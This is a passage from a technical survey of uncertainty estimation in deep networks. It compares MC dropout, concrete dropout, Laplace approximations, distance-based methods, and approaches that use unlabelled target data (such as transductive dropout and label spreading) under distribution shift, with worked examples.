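A wide network can reduce the spread by dividing the output among many units. With 100 copies of the unit and a dropout rate of 0.5, training reduces the standard deviation at x = 1 from 1 to about 0.2. This reduction comes from the number of units, and more data would not increase it.

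Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) make the same objection for networks in general in *Concrete Dropout*. At a fixed dropout rate, a network can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, and can eliminate it only by setting them to zero, which would ruin its predictions. They conclude that the rate must fall towards zero as data accumulate.

Some evidence suggests that the weights can compensate for the dropout rate. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The spreads of their predictions differed early in training but were almost indistinguishable by the end. The networks all trained on the same data, so the comparison does not show that the spread shrinks when data are added.

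### Learning the dropout rate

Concrete dropout treats the rate of each layer as one more number to learn. It adds a penalty to the average training loss for each layer:

(1/N) · [ (l²(1 − p)/2) · ‖M‖² − K · H(p) ]

Here ‖M‖² is the sum of the layer's squared weights, l sets the strength of weight decay, K is the number of units feeding the layer, and H(p) is the entropy of the random choice to keep or drop one unit. This entropy is highest at p = 0.5, so subtracting it pushes the dropout rate towards 0.5, more strongly when K is large. Fitting the labels usually favours a lower rate. Because the penalty is divided by N, the labels have more influence as the dataset grows.

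Training adjusts numbers by following smooth changes in the loss, but an on-off draw jumps between two values. Concrete dropout replaces it with a smooth approximation:

s = sigmoid( [ln p − ln(1 − p) + ln u − ln(1 − u)] / 0.1 )

The random number u is uniform between 0 and 1, and the unit's output is multiplied by 1 − s. At a dropout rate of p = 0.2, u = 0.5 gives s ≈ 0.000001, which leaves the unit on, and u = 0.9 gives s ≈ 0.9997, which switches it off. Intermediate values are rare, but s now changes smoothly with p.

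Gal and colleagues tested this on points from a straight line with added noise, using a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the epistemic spread shrank. The learned dropout rates also fell, as they should with more data, but only from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. On handwritten digits, the rates in the first two layers fell to zero while those in later layers changed little.

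Concrete dropout brought modest gains. In labelling the pixels of road scenes, it scored 67.4% on a measure of overlap with the correct regions, compared with 67.2% for a hand-tuned dropout rate and 65.8% without dropout. Calibration also improved slightly. On nine small regression datasets, its log-likelihood was better than hand-tuned dropout's on four and worse on five, even after a final refit of the noise level. Its clearest advantage is that it finds a good dropout rate without training a large network repeatedly.

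A learned rate can also fall too quickly. For the single linear unit with a noise variance of 1, and ignoring the weight penalty, the best rate after N examples is 1/(1 + e^(2N)). The rate is 0.12 after one example and about two in a billion after ten, when the exact posterior still has a standard deviation of 0.32. The large networks in the straight-line test had the opposite problem, so learning the rate is not enough to make the spread the right size. Transductive dropout, which a later section covers, instead adds unlabelled target inputs to training.

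### Comparisons with more exact methods

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, compared MC dropout with methods that follow Bayesian inference more closely. Their main task was to fit a wavy curve with one input between −1.3 and 1.3, using 15, 50 or 150 noisy points. They left out all points between −0.5 and 0.5, so a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should be higher in that gap and beyond the ends of the data.

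The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. It was compared with a Gaussian process and with a small Bayesian neural network whose posterior was sampled by a slow but fairly accurate Markov chain method. Both comparison methods gave wider uncertainty bands where there were no data. MC dropout gave a band of nearly constant width, sometimes narrower in the empty regions than near the training points. Increasing the label noise from a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.2 widened the band overall but did not make it wider in the gap than elsewhere.

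They repeated the comparison with two inputs and a circular hole in the training data. They trained the network on 10,000 points and the Gaussian process on 500, so that both fitted the training region about equally well. The Gaussian process was uncertain inside the hole. The dropout network made large errors there, but the spread of its predictions was the same as elsewhere.

The results also depended on the random seed. Among four dropout networks trained on the same task, the largest mean squared error was more than twice the smallest. When Djupskås and colleagues pooled the predictions of networks with different seeds, the band widened in the empty regions, much as it did for the Bayesian methods. It resembled the Bayesian bands even more closely when they trained the networks without dropout, as a deep ensemble.

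These results refute any general claim that MC dropout becomes more uncertain away from the data. They are much weaker evidence about how often it fails in large networks, because the dropout network had only 32 units per layer. It also used a different activation function from the Bayesian network, which may explain part of the difference between their results. When Gal and Ghahramani used five layers of 1,024 units, the spread grew beyond the end of the carbon dioxide record with one activation function but stayed bounded with another. Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method entirely would require further experiments.

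Image classifiers provide more relevant evidence, though on a different question. In *CUPID*, Xu and Fan (2026) tested MC dropout on two collections of medical images. Its AUROC for detecting misclassified images was 0.768 on GLV2 and 0.829 on HAM10000. Rate-In, which adjusts the dropout rates for each input after training, reached 0.815 and 0.846, so the choice of rate matters on real images too. These scores are well above chance, but they don't contradict the curve-fitting results, because a score that detects errors caused by blur, for example, may still fail on unfamiliar images.

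CUPID is a small module that attaches to a trained network. It changes the network's internal features as much as possible while keeping the change in the output as small as possible, and its epistemic score is the output change that remains. A second score estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The aleatoric score had the higher AUROC on GLV2 (0.870, against 0.769 for the epistemic score), but the epistemic score had the higher AUROC on HAM10000 (0.855 against 0.769). A hospital without labels could not tell which score to use.

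### The last-layer Laplace approximation

A Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights. The Gaussian is wider in directions where the loss rises less sharply, because the data determine the weights less precisely there. The last-layer version fits the Gaussian only over the final layer's weights and treats all earlier layers as fixed.

Let φ(x) be the list of numbers, or features, that the network passes to its last layer for input x. For regression with noise variance σ², the formulas are

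H = (1/σ²) Σ_i φ(x_i) φ(x_i)ᵀ + λI

epistemic variance at x = φ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ φ(x)

The sum runs over the labelled training examples, and λ is the inverse variance of the prior on each weight. Every new example adds to H, so the variance cannot increase if the features are fixed. With a single feature equal to 1 for every example and σ² = 1, the variance is 1/(N + λ), which matches the exact posterior. In the same setting, the variance from MC dropout did not depend on N in this way.

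In a classifier with two classes, p_i(1 − p_i) replaces 1/σ² inside the sum, where p_i is the predicted probability for example i. If the last layer gives a patch a score m, with variance v, the probability of tumour becomes approximately

sigmoid( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

A score of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 when v is zero, but only 0.79 when v is 20. The correction moves uncertain predictions towards 0.5 but never changes the predicted class.

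The calculation is manageable even for a large network. It needs no retraining or repeated passes through the network. ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its last layer, so a classifier for tumour and normal tissue needs about 2.1 million numbers, one for each pair of features, compared with about 3 × 10¹⁴ for all pairs of weights in the network.

The obvious weakness is that the method treats the features as known. If the earlier layers give a patch with a new stain the same features as familiar tissue, the variance will be low even if the prediction is very wrong. A later section considers Laplace approximations on features learned from unlabelled data.

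### Distance and density in feature space

Other methods estimate uncertainty from how far an input's features are from those of the training examples. *Uncertainty Estimation* (van Amersfoort, 2022) develops several that need only one pass through the network. They all have to deal with feature collapse, in which the network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because a classifier only needs features that separate the classes it was trained on.

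The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) addresses collapse by limiting how much each layer can stretch or squeeze distances. Many image networks consist of blocks that compute x + g(x), adding a correction g(x) to their input. If g never stretches a distance by more than a factor c, with c below 1, then for any two inputs x and x′ the outputs h and h′ satisfy

(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h − h′‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

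The lower limit prevents the block from mapping clearly different inputs to the same point. SNGP enforces a limit on g by rescaling the weights during training.

It also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. It computes D new features, φ(x) = √(2/D) · cos(Wh(x) + b), where W and b are fixed random numbers, and applies the last-layer Laplace formula to them. With these cosine features, two inputs count as similar only if their features h are close together, so the variance is low near training examples and rises to the prior variance far from them.

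Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) uses the same kind of constraint on distances but keeps an ordinary last layer. After training, it fits one Gaussian to the features of each class c, with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c, and weights it by that class's share π_c of the training set. The density at a new feature vector z is

q(z) = Σ_c π_c · N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

A low density indicates epistemic uncertainty. For inputs with high density, the entropy of the predicted probabilities indicates aleatoric uncertainty.

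DDU's density can rank inputs, but it does not measure how much it would help to label more data. Van Amersfoort requires any uncertainty estimate to generally fall as training data are added. A density always integrates to 1, so if a hospital labelled ten times as many patches of the same kinds and the features stayed the same, the density at each point would hardly change, whereas SNGP's variance would fall. Neither method measures whether an unusual patch is hard to classify.

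Estimating density directly from the pixels avoids feature collapse, but it fails because in high dimensions the points with the highest density can be unlike any real example. For instance, if an image has 3,072 pixel values, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest when every value is 0, which gives a uniform grey square. Its density is about e¹⁵³⁶ times that of a typical image, yet the distribution would almost never produce anything like it. Smooth, low-contrast images can get high densities for the same reason. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs have assigned higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs.

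Using features reduces this problem because there are fewer of them and they vary mostly in ways that matter for the classes. It doesn't remove the problem, since a Gaussian's density in 2,048 dimensions also peaks where there are almost no examples.

### Separating noisy labels from scarce data

If a model is uncertain about some patches, the second hospital needs to know whether to label more of them or to label them more carefully. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) proposes two estimators that together help to answer this. Both estimate how much a prediction would vary if the training data had been different. Noisy training labels add to that variation because they make the learned function less certain. This effect is separate from the noise in the new patch's own label.

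The method replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained weights. The features φ(x) are now the rates at which the prediction at x changes with each weight. With F as the sum of φ(x_i)φ(x_i)ᵀ over the training examples and λ as the strength of weight decay, the influence of training label i on the prediction at x is

a_i(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (F + λI)⁻¹ φ(x_i)

In this notation, the two estimators are

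Ho(x) = σ̂² Σ_i a_i(x)²

HeC3(x) = Σ_i û_i² a_i(x)²

Ho assumes that all labels are equally noisy and uses the average squared training error, σ̂². HeC3 uses a separate error û_i for each example, which is the error the linear model would make on that example if it were trained on all the others.

Suppose λ is zero and a training set has three kinds of patch that share no features: 500 clean patches with training errors of 0.1, 500 noisy ones with errors of 1, and five scarce ones with errors of 0.1.

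| Kind of patch | Ho | HeC3 | HeC3 ÷ Ho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 500 examples | 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.02 |
| Noisy, 500 examples | 0.001 | 0.002 | 2.0 |
| Scarce, 5 examples | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.03 |

Ho is high only for the scarce patches and does not distinguish noisy patches from clean ones. HeC3 is high for both the noisy and the scarce patches. The ratio is high only for the noisy ones, so a high ratio may be a reason to improve the labels, while a high Ho may be a reason to collect more.

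Nodet and George tested this on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They grouped the original classes into two larger ones, then gave random labels to one original class and removed another from training. The ratio identified test pictures from the randomly labelled class almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97 for digits and 0.99 for clothing. The missing class was harder to identify. Ho reached 0.80 for digits and 0.69 for clothing, and the clothing result varied widely between runs. The ratio also predicted which wrong answers would become right after they corrected the random labels and trained further, with an AUROC above 0.9 on both datasets. When they added the missing class instead, no score predicted this with an AUROC above 0.81.

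The formulas suggest one reason for the weaker results. If an input has features that no training example shares, every a_i(x) is zero, so Ho and HeC3 are both zero. By contrast, a Laplace approximation gives such an input the full variance of the prior. The two estimators measure how strongly the prediction depends on the training labels, so they are a poor guide to uncertainty where no label has any influence. They also leave out bias, which Jiménez and colleagues count as epistemic uncertainty.

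For large networks, F has far too many entries to store. Nodet and George treat each layer separately and approximate its part of F by combining two much smaller matrices. They compare the estimators with a ten-member ensemble on CIFAR-10, using AUROC to measure how well each detects misclassified images.

| Method | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, ten networks | 0.88 | 0.80 |
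| HeC3, all layers | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Ho, all layers | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| HeC3, last layer only | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Ho, last layer only | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The estimators took minutes to compute, while training the ensemble of transformers took hours. The estimators performed almost as well as the ensemble on the ResNet but clearly worse on the transformer. They were designed for regression, and Nodet and George leave a proper version for classifiers to future work.

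Ho and the regression form of the Laplace approximation give the same variance when λ is negligible, so Ho's last-layer results are relevant to Laplace. Restricting Ho to the last layer lowered its AUROC on the ResNet from 0.85 to 0.67. This is indirect evidence that much of the useful uncertainty is in the earlier layers, which the last-layer Laplace approximation treats as fixed.

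## Why unlabelled inputs help only with an added assumption

The methods described so far learn from labelled patches, but the second hospital has only unlabelled ones. Treating these as more data and updating as usual does not change the posterior of a conventional Bayesian neural network (BNN).

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each weight setting by the probability that the setting gave to the new data. A patch x with the label "tumour" contributes the factor p(tumour | x, w), so settings that predicted a tumour gain. If the label is unknown, the factor is the sum over every label the patch could have:

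Σ_y p(y | x, w) = 1

Every setting gets the same factor, however confident or wrong its prediction is. For any collection U of unlabelled inputs, it follows that

p(w | U) = p(w) and p(w | D, U) = p(w | D)

*Incorporating Unlabelled Data into Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sharma, Rainforth and colleagues, 2023) starts from this result, which holds for any number of source and target inputs.

A BNN describes only the label given the input, so one might hope to fix this by adding a model of the inputs themselves. Liang, Mukherjee and West (2007), in *The Use of Unlabeled Data in Predictive Modeling*, show when that works. If v stands for the parameters of the input model, the joint posterior is

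p(w, v | D, U) ∝ p(w, v) · p(labels | labelled inputs, w) · p(all inputs | v)

If w and v are independent in the prior, then p(w, v) = p(w) p(v), and the right-hand side splits into one factor containing only w and another containing only v. The unlabelled patches appear only in the factor for v, so they leave the classifier's posterior unchanged, even though they can show in detail which stains are common.

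The independence fails in models that describe inputs through their labels. Suppose tumour patches follow one distribution and normal patches another. The parameters of these distributions determine both how common a patch is and which label it probably has, so unlabelled patches give information about the labels. *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, a survey by Mey and Loog (2019), describes a related argument that unlabelled inputs can help if the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms, but not if the input causes the label. Pathology fits the first case, because a tumour changes how tissue looks. But an ordinary classifier doesn't model how tumours look, so it can't use this without an added assumption.

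### Three ways round the obstacle

One way is to tie the label to the structure of the inputs. Mey and Loog describe several closely related assumptions:

- Smoothness: inputs that are close together probably have the same label.
- Clusters: inputs in the same cluster probably have the same label.
- Low-density separation: the boundary between classes runs through regions with few inputs.
- Manifold: inputs have similar labels if they are close along the curved surface on which the data lie.

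Knowing that the data lie on a low-dimensional surface helps only if the surface is informative about the labels. Mey and Loog cite a proof for regression that knowing only that the data lie on such a surface gives no faster learning rate, because a purely supervised method can adapt to the surface too.

The link between inputs and labels can also come from how the dataset was built. *Semi-supervised learning objectives as log-likelihoods in a generative model of data curation* (2020) starts from the fact that people often build datasets by keeping only images on which several annotators agree. If S annotators label an image independently, the probability that they all agree is Σ_y p(y | x, w)^S. With one annotator, this is always 1. With two, it is 0.82 for a network that predicts 0.9 and 0.5 for one that predicts 0.5, so an image's presence in the dataset is evidence for the more confident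 network. In a simulation with 100 labelled points and up to 1,600 unlabelled ones, the unlabelled points did not help a BNN when there was one annotator, but improved its test log-likelihood when there were several. The second hospital's slides were not selected this way, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

Unlabelled inputs can also help correct a poor approximation to the exact posterior, without changing the posterior itself. Chan, Alaa and colleagues (2020), in *Unlabelled Data Improves Bayesian Uncertainty Calibration under Covariate Shift*, accept that a true Bayesian model with a suitable prior would ignore unlabelled target data. But nobody can compute that model's posterior for a useful network, and MC dropout can give predictions as certain far from the training data as near it. Their method, transductive dropout, trains the predictions to vary more on target inputs than on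 source inputs. This also requires assuming that the exact posterior would be less certain where labelled data are scarce.

The remaining option is to use the unlabelled inputs only to identify where predictions matter. Suppose the true relation is y = x², the model can only draw straight lines, and the labelled inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The best line is y = 2x − 2/3. If the unlabelled target inputs all fall between 1 and 2, we can give weight only to the labelled examples in that range. The best line then becomes y = 3x − 13/6, and the average squared error on the target falls from 0.089 to 0.006. Given enough labels, a model that could represent the curve exactly would gain nothing from this weighting. Mey and Loog report a similar theorem for unlabelled source data, that reweighting has a long-run advantage only if the model is misspecified. Large networks can fit almost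 any curve, so they probably have less to gain.

### Two clusters

Suppose the patches form two separate clusters, with one patch labelled tumour in the first and one labelled normal in the second. A new patch lies in the first cluster but far from its labelled patch. Without the cluster assumption, nothing links labels to clusters, and the new patch's probability of being a tumour is 0.5.

Now assume that a cluster has a 0.9 chance of sharing a single label, and that otherwise the far patch is 50-50. The probability becomes

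0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

and the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.199 nats. The unlabelled patches contributed by showing that the two patches belong to one cluster. The figure of 0.9 did not come from them, and more unlabelled patches could not test it. A second label could. If another patch in the cluster is also a tumour, the probability for the far patch rises to 0.97, and if it is normal, the probability drops back to 0.5.

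If the assumption is false and labels in the cluster are evenly mixed, predictions of 0.95 are right half the time. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is then 1.52, more than twice the 0.693 from predicting 0.5. If some clusters contain a single label and the rest are evenly mixed, predicting 0.95 gives a lower average NLL than predicting 0.5 only when more than about 56% of clusters contain a single label.

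In pathology, the clusters might reflect stains instead of tissue types. A single labelled tumour patch from the second hospital would then give all of that hospital's patches a 0.95 probability of tumour.

No general method avoids this risk. Mey and Loog describe a proof that, for a broad family of classifiers, there is always some labelling of the unlabelled inputs for which the semi-supervised classifier does worse than the supervised one. *Density-sensitive semisupervised inference* (2012) therefore uses the data to estimate how strongly to link labels to the density of inputs.

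Unlabelled data may not help much even when the cluster assumption holds. *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting* (2019) analyses clusters that match the labels and shows that combining labelled and unlabelled data clearly beats using either alone only in a rather narrow range of settings. For example, when the clusters overlap heavily, the labelled data alone are almost as good as both together.

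Clusters are harder to find when inputs have more dimensions. *Generalization Bounds For Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Learning With Autoencoders* (2019) restates a theorem in which m unlabelled inputs can be as good as exact knowledge of the clusters, provided the gap between clusters exceeds a constant times ((ln m)²/m)^(1/N), where N is the number of dimensions. For the 600,030 unlabelled target patches in Camelyon17, with the constant fixed, the required gap is eight times larger in 13 dimensions than in three. In 13 dimensions, ten times as many patches would reduce the gap by only 14%.

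### More uncertainty or less

Unlabelled inputs reduced uncertainty in the two-cluster example, but Chan and colleagues use them to increase it, because they treat an input's presence in the target set as a sign that the labelled data represent it poorly. Other methods also disagree about whether unlabelled inputs should raise or lower uncertainty, even when they all work by changing the prior.

*Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift* (Zhou and Levine, 2021) assumes that most inputs people give to a classifier have one clear label. It multiplies the prior probability of each weight setting by exp(−αH), which favours confident networks. Here H is the average entropy of the network's predictions on the target inputs, and α sets the strength of this preference. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) instead multiplies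 the prior by the product of the probabilities that the network gives to all possible labels, which is largest when every label is equally likely. The table shows the factor that one unlabelled patch contributes for two different networks.

| Rule | Network predicting 0.5 | Network predicting 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional BNN | 1 | 1 |
| Two annotators agreed | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Zhou and Levine, α = 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
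| Slavutsky and Blei | 0.25 | 0.0099 |

The same patch nearly doubles the odds of the confident network under Zhou and Levine's prior, but divides them by about 25 under Slavutsky and Blei's prior.

Zhou and Levine recognise that a single network trained with their method will probably be overconfident, so they average an ensemble. Suppose two networks give a patch tumour probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and training moves these to 0.99 and 0.01. The average is still 0.5, but the mutual information rises from 0.08 to 0.64 nats. Uncertainty that counted as aleatoric now counts as epistemic, which is correct if the patch has a clear label. But if both networks start at 0.7, both move to 0.99 and the uncertainty almost disappears, whether or not they are right.

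Slavutsky and Blei motivate their prior with the example of a feature that hardly varies in the training data. The labels can't determine its coefficient, so predictions should become less certain when the feature takes a new value. A sufficiently broad fixed prior would also produce this effect, consistent with Chan and colleagues' point about suitable priors. Slavutsky and Blei also warn against raising uncertainty merely because an input is far from the training data. Distant inputs may be easy to classify if the labelled examples lie close to the boundary between classes, whereas inputs near the boundary are hard to classify if the labelled examples lie only at the extremes.

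Whether unlabelled data should make the model more or less confident depends on the patch. If a target patch belongs to a cluster that contains reliable labels, the cluster assumption supports more confidence. If a new stain puts the patches in a separate cluster with no labels, the assumption implies that they share a label but not which one, so the model should stay uncertain. For these patches, Zhou and Levine's prior pushes each network towards a confident prediction, while transductive dropout pushes the predictions apart. A few labels from the second hospital would be better evidence of which method is appropriate than any number of unlabelled slides.

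### Probabilistic label spreading

Klees, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Label Spreading*, developed a method in which unlabelled inputs reduce uncertainty by connecting images to labelled ones. It estimates the probabilities with which human annotators would choose each label for the images in a dataset, using few annotations:

1. Convert every image into features with CLIP, and compress these to 20 numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar images close together.
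2. Link each image to its 20 nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer ones. A matrix S holds the scaled strengths.
3. Pick an image at random and ask one annotator for its label.
4. Spread that label along the links. The credit that image q receives from image i is proportional to entry (q, i) of (I − αS)⁻¹ = I + αS + α²S² + …, scaled so that the annotated image receives 1. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how far labels spread.
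5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, adding up each image's credit for each class. The estimated probability of a class is its share of the image's total credit.

Klees and colleagues treat the total credit as a number of virtual annotations and calculate a confidence interval from it. If an image has 8 credits for "cat" and 2 for "dog", the estimate for "cat" is 0.8 and the 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.94. With 80 and 20 credits, the estimate is the same but the interval narrows to 0.71 to 0.87. The estimate of 0.8 reflects disagreement among annotators, which is aleatoric uncertainty, and the width of the interval reflects epistemic uncertainty. An image that receives no credit gets equal probabilities for all classes.

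They prove that the estimates are consistent, meaning that they approach the true probabilities as the dataset and the number of annotations grow. The main assumption is a precise form of smoothness. If p(x) is the list of label probabilities at x, then for some constant L

‖p(x) − p(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

The proof also requires the inputs to fill a connected region without sparse patches. For n images with d features, α must approach 1 as 1 − n^(−1/(d+1)). The number of annotations needed is on the order of n^(1 − 1/(2(d+1))) · ln n, so the number per image tends to zero as n grows.

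The theorem shows that label spreading is consistent, but not that unlabelled images reduce the number of annotations needed. With 20 features, the number per image is proportional to n^(−1/42) · ln n, which increases until n reaches about 10¹⁸. Ordinary kernel regression, which averages nearby annotations and ignores unlabelled images, is also consistent under this kind of smoothness.

The experiments test that more directly because they include kernel regression. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimated probabilities after tuning both methods. The budget is the number of annotations as a percentage of the number of images or points.

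| Dataset | Budget | Label spreading | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons (artificial) | 1% | 0.112 | 0.267 |
| Two moons (artificial) | 10% | 0.053 | 0.060 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.116 | 0.114 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| CIFAR-10-H | 1% | 0.128 | 0.131 |
| CIFAR-10-H | 10% | 0.109 | 0.110 |
| Traffic signs | 1% | 0.098 | 0.095 |
| Traffic signs | 10% | 0.087 | 0.086 |

The large gain is on two moons, a standard artificial dataset of two crescent-shaped clusters, although results at the 1% budget varied widely between runs. On the image datasets, the differences are small, with some gains and some losses. Most of the useful structure in those datasets probably comes from the features. But the comparison may understate the value of unlabelled images, because UMAP also uses them when it compresses the features.

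The confidence intervals also depend on how much smoothness the user assumes. Raising α increases the total credit without adding annotations, so the intervals narrow. These intervals do not account for labels that spread to images where they are wrong. Klees and colleagues offer a wider interval that does, but calculating it requires L, which they knew in their demonstration because they had chosen the true curve.

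## Penalising predictions at unlabelled inputs

The training loss can reflect the assumption that predictions should be less certain where labels are scarce. The network learns from its labelled inputs as usual. It also makes predictions at unlabelled inputs, and a penalty raises the loss if those predictions are too certain. Methods differ greatly in their rules for what counts as too certain.

### Transductive dropout

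In MC dropout, the dropout rate is normally the same for every input. Chan and colleagues make it depend on the input. A second network reads each input and returns a rate between 0 and 1, which the main network then uses for that input. The two networks train together on labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs:

1. Run the main network M times on each input, switching off different units each time.
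2. Compute the variance v of the M outputs.
3. For source inputs, add the squared error of the average output to the loss.
4. For all inputs, add a penalty that is low when v is small at source inputs and large at target inputs.

The penalty uses v to classify inputs as source or target. The quantity v/(1 + v) always lies between 0 and 1, and it serves as the probability that the input came from the target. The cross-entropy loss for this classification is

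source input: −ln(1 − v/(1 + v)) = ln(1 + v)

target input: −ln(v/(1 + v)) = ln(1 + 1/v)

At v = 0.25, the probability of "target" is 0.2, so the loss is 0.22 for a source input and 1.61 for a target input. At v = 4, the two losses swap. The formula in the paper lacks the minus signs. Minimising it as printed would reward high variance on source inputs and low variance on target inputs, the opposite of the method's purpose. Chan and colleagues call the penalty a cross-entropy loss, so the omission is almost certainly a misprint.

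The first test of transductive dropout used a curve with one input. The 50 labelled inputs came from a normal distribution with a mean of 7, and the 50 unlabelled target inputs from one with a mean of 11. MC dropout's intervals stayed narrow beyond the labelled points. Transductive dropout fitted the labelled points about as well and gave wider intervals at the target points.

### What sets the size of the variance

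Chan and colleagues do not derive which variance the penalty favours, but a short calculation gives it. Suppose there are n source inputs with density p(x) and m target inputs with density p′(x). The expected penalty at x is

n p(x) ln(1 + v) + m p′(x) [ln(1 + v) − ln v]

Setting its derivative with respect to v to zero gives

v = m p′(x) / (n p(x))

By itself, the penalty drives the variance to the ratio of target to source density, weighted by the sample sizes. This ratio does not depend on the labels, so recording them in millimetres instead of centimetres would leave it unchanged, whereas a true posterior variance would become 100 times larger. The ratio falls as labelled inputs accumulate, as an epistemic variance should. But it doubles when the number of unlabelled inputs doubles, although they contain no evidence that the predictions are worse.

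The mismatch can be large. In the one-input example, if both distributions have a variance of 4, the formula gives v = e^(x − 9). The penalty alone would then lead to a standard deviation of 0.37 at the centre of the source data and 2.7 at the centre of the target data, although the noise in the labels has a standard deviation of only 0.1. In practice, the squared error and the weight on the penalty also affect the result.

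The ratio also differs from what Chan and colleagues wanted, because it depends on target density as well, while they wanted variance to rise as source density falls. Suppose two kinds of patient are equally common in the labelled source data, but the second is ten times as common as the first in the target data. The penalty favours ten times the variance for the second kind, even though the labelled data cover both equally well.

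### A test on prostate cancer patients

Chan and colleagues trained networks to predict mortality from prostate cancer using 240,486 patients from a US programme, and tested them on 10,086 generally older patients from a British one. They had no British labels for tuning, so they set aside a tenth of the US patients for it, chosen partly for their resemblance to the British ones. The table gives the AUROC for predicting mortality, the AUROC for detecting the model's own errors, and the average width of the 95% interval for a patient's risk.

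| Method | AUROC, mortality | AUROC, own errors | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.729 | 0.730 | 0.093 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.151 |
| Deep ensemble, ten networks | 0.761 | 0.782 | 0.037 |
| Input-dependent dropout, no penalty | 0.836 | 0.808 | 0.197 |
| Transductive dropout | 0.861 | 0.857 | 0.130 |

Transductive dropout did best on both AUROC measures. For detecting errors, it scored 0.127 higher than MC dropout, but 0.078 of that came from letting the dropout rate depend on the input, which needs no unlabelled data. The penalty added the other 0.049. Comparisons of this score between models are only approximate.

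The intervals suggest that the penalty did not mainly determine the size of the variance. The ratio of British to US patients was 0.042, so for a kind of patient equally common in both groups, the penalty alone favours a standard deviation of about 0.20. The average interval corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 0.03.

Chan and colleagues also counted how many more patients would correctly receive treatment if doctors reviewed everyone whose interval reached a 15% risk. They found 189 with transductive dropout, 76 with concrete dropout and 8 with the ensemble. These figures are correct only if the doctors are always right, and they leave out the patients whom doctors would review needlessly.

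The test suits the method in two ways. First, the model made its errors on patients who were rare in the US data. Those patients were 74 on average, compared with 66 in the US data and 70 in the British data. Second, the data had few features: age, a blood marker, tumour grade, clinical stage and treatment. With so many US patients and so few features, most kinds of British patient probably also appear in the US data, so the density ratio is moderate and varies usefully between patients.

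With images, however, if two hospitals stain their slides differently, a network can probably identify the hospital for almost every patch. The density ratio would then be close to zero for source patches and very large for target patches. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, and the penalty favours that maximum wherever the weighted ratio is above 0.25. It would therefore favour the same variance for nearly every target patch, and the pathologist would not learn which ones to check. Chan and colleagues did not test the method on images. Their other tests used three small public datasets, and transductive dropout was best at detecting errors on all three, though its lead on two was within the reported margins of error.

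### Noise contrastive priors

A designer can state directly what the predictions should look like at chosen inputs, called context points, instead of deriving the variance from the density of inputs. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) argue in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* that this is easier than choosing a prior over weights, because it is hard to tell what a normal distribution over millions of weights implies for predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

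Their method does not need any unlabelled data. It makes context points by adding random noise to the labelled inputs. If x is a training input with label y, then x̃ = x + noise is a context point, and the designer chooses a wide normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation σ for the prediction there. The training loss is

−E[ln p(y | x)] + KL( Normal(y, σ²) ‖ network's distribution at x̃ )

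The second distribution describes the network's epistemic uncertainty about the mean, which comes from a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights. The penalty is much larger for too little uncertainty than for too much. If σ is 1 and the network's mean is correct, the divergence is 47 nats when the network's standard deviation is 0.1, but only 1.8 nats when it is 10.

The designer now explicitly chooses the scale of the uncertainty at context points, in the units of the label. This is better than letting sample sizes set the scale, but the choice is still an assumption, and the designer cannot tell from unlabelled inputs whether σ should be 1 or 10.

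Hafner and colleagues hypothesise that raising uncertainty just outside the training data is enough, because the effect will spread outwards. They tested this on a wavy curve with labels available only in two bands. The network chose which points to label next using its own uncertainty estimates, so bad estimates would lead to uninformative choices. Networks with the noise penalty had lower errors than an ordinary approximate Bayesian network, which was overconfident between and beyond the bands. Hafner and colleagues also report improving on published results for predicting flight delays from eight variables.

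The hypothesis is less plausible for images. Pope and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10 images vary along 26 or fewer dimensions. Noise added independently to every pixel moves an image in a random direction, so at most about 9% of the movement lies along those dimensions, and the result is a grainy picture of the same object. A network could learn to be uncertain about grainy images but remain confident about images with a new stain. Unlabelled images can help because they show changes that occur in practice.

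### Priors over whole functions

Function-space variational inference extends this idea from single predictions to whole functions. Ordinary variational inference keeps the distribution over weights close to a prior over weights. But different weights can compute the same function, for example if two units in a layer swap places, so a difference between weight distributions may not matter. The function-space version keeps the label-fitting term and compares distributions over functions f instead:

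−E_q[ln p(D | f)] + KL(q(f) ‖ p(f))

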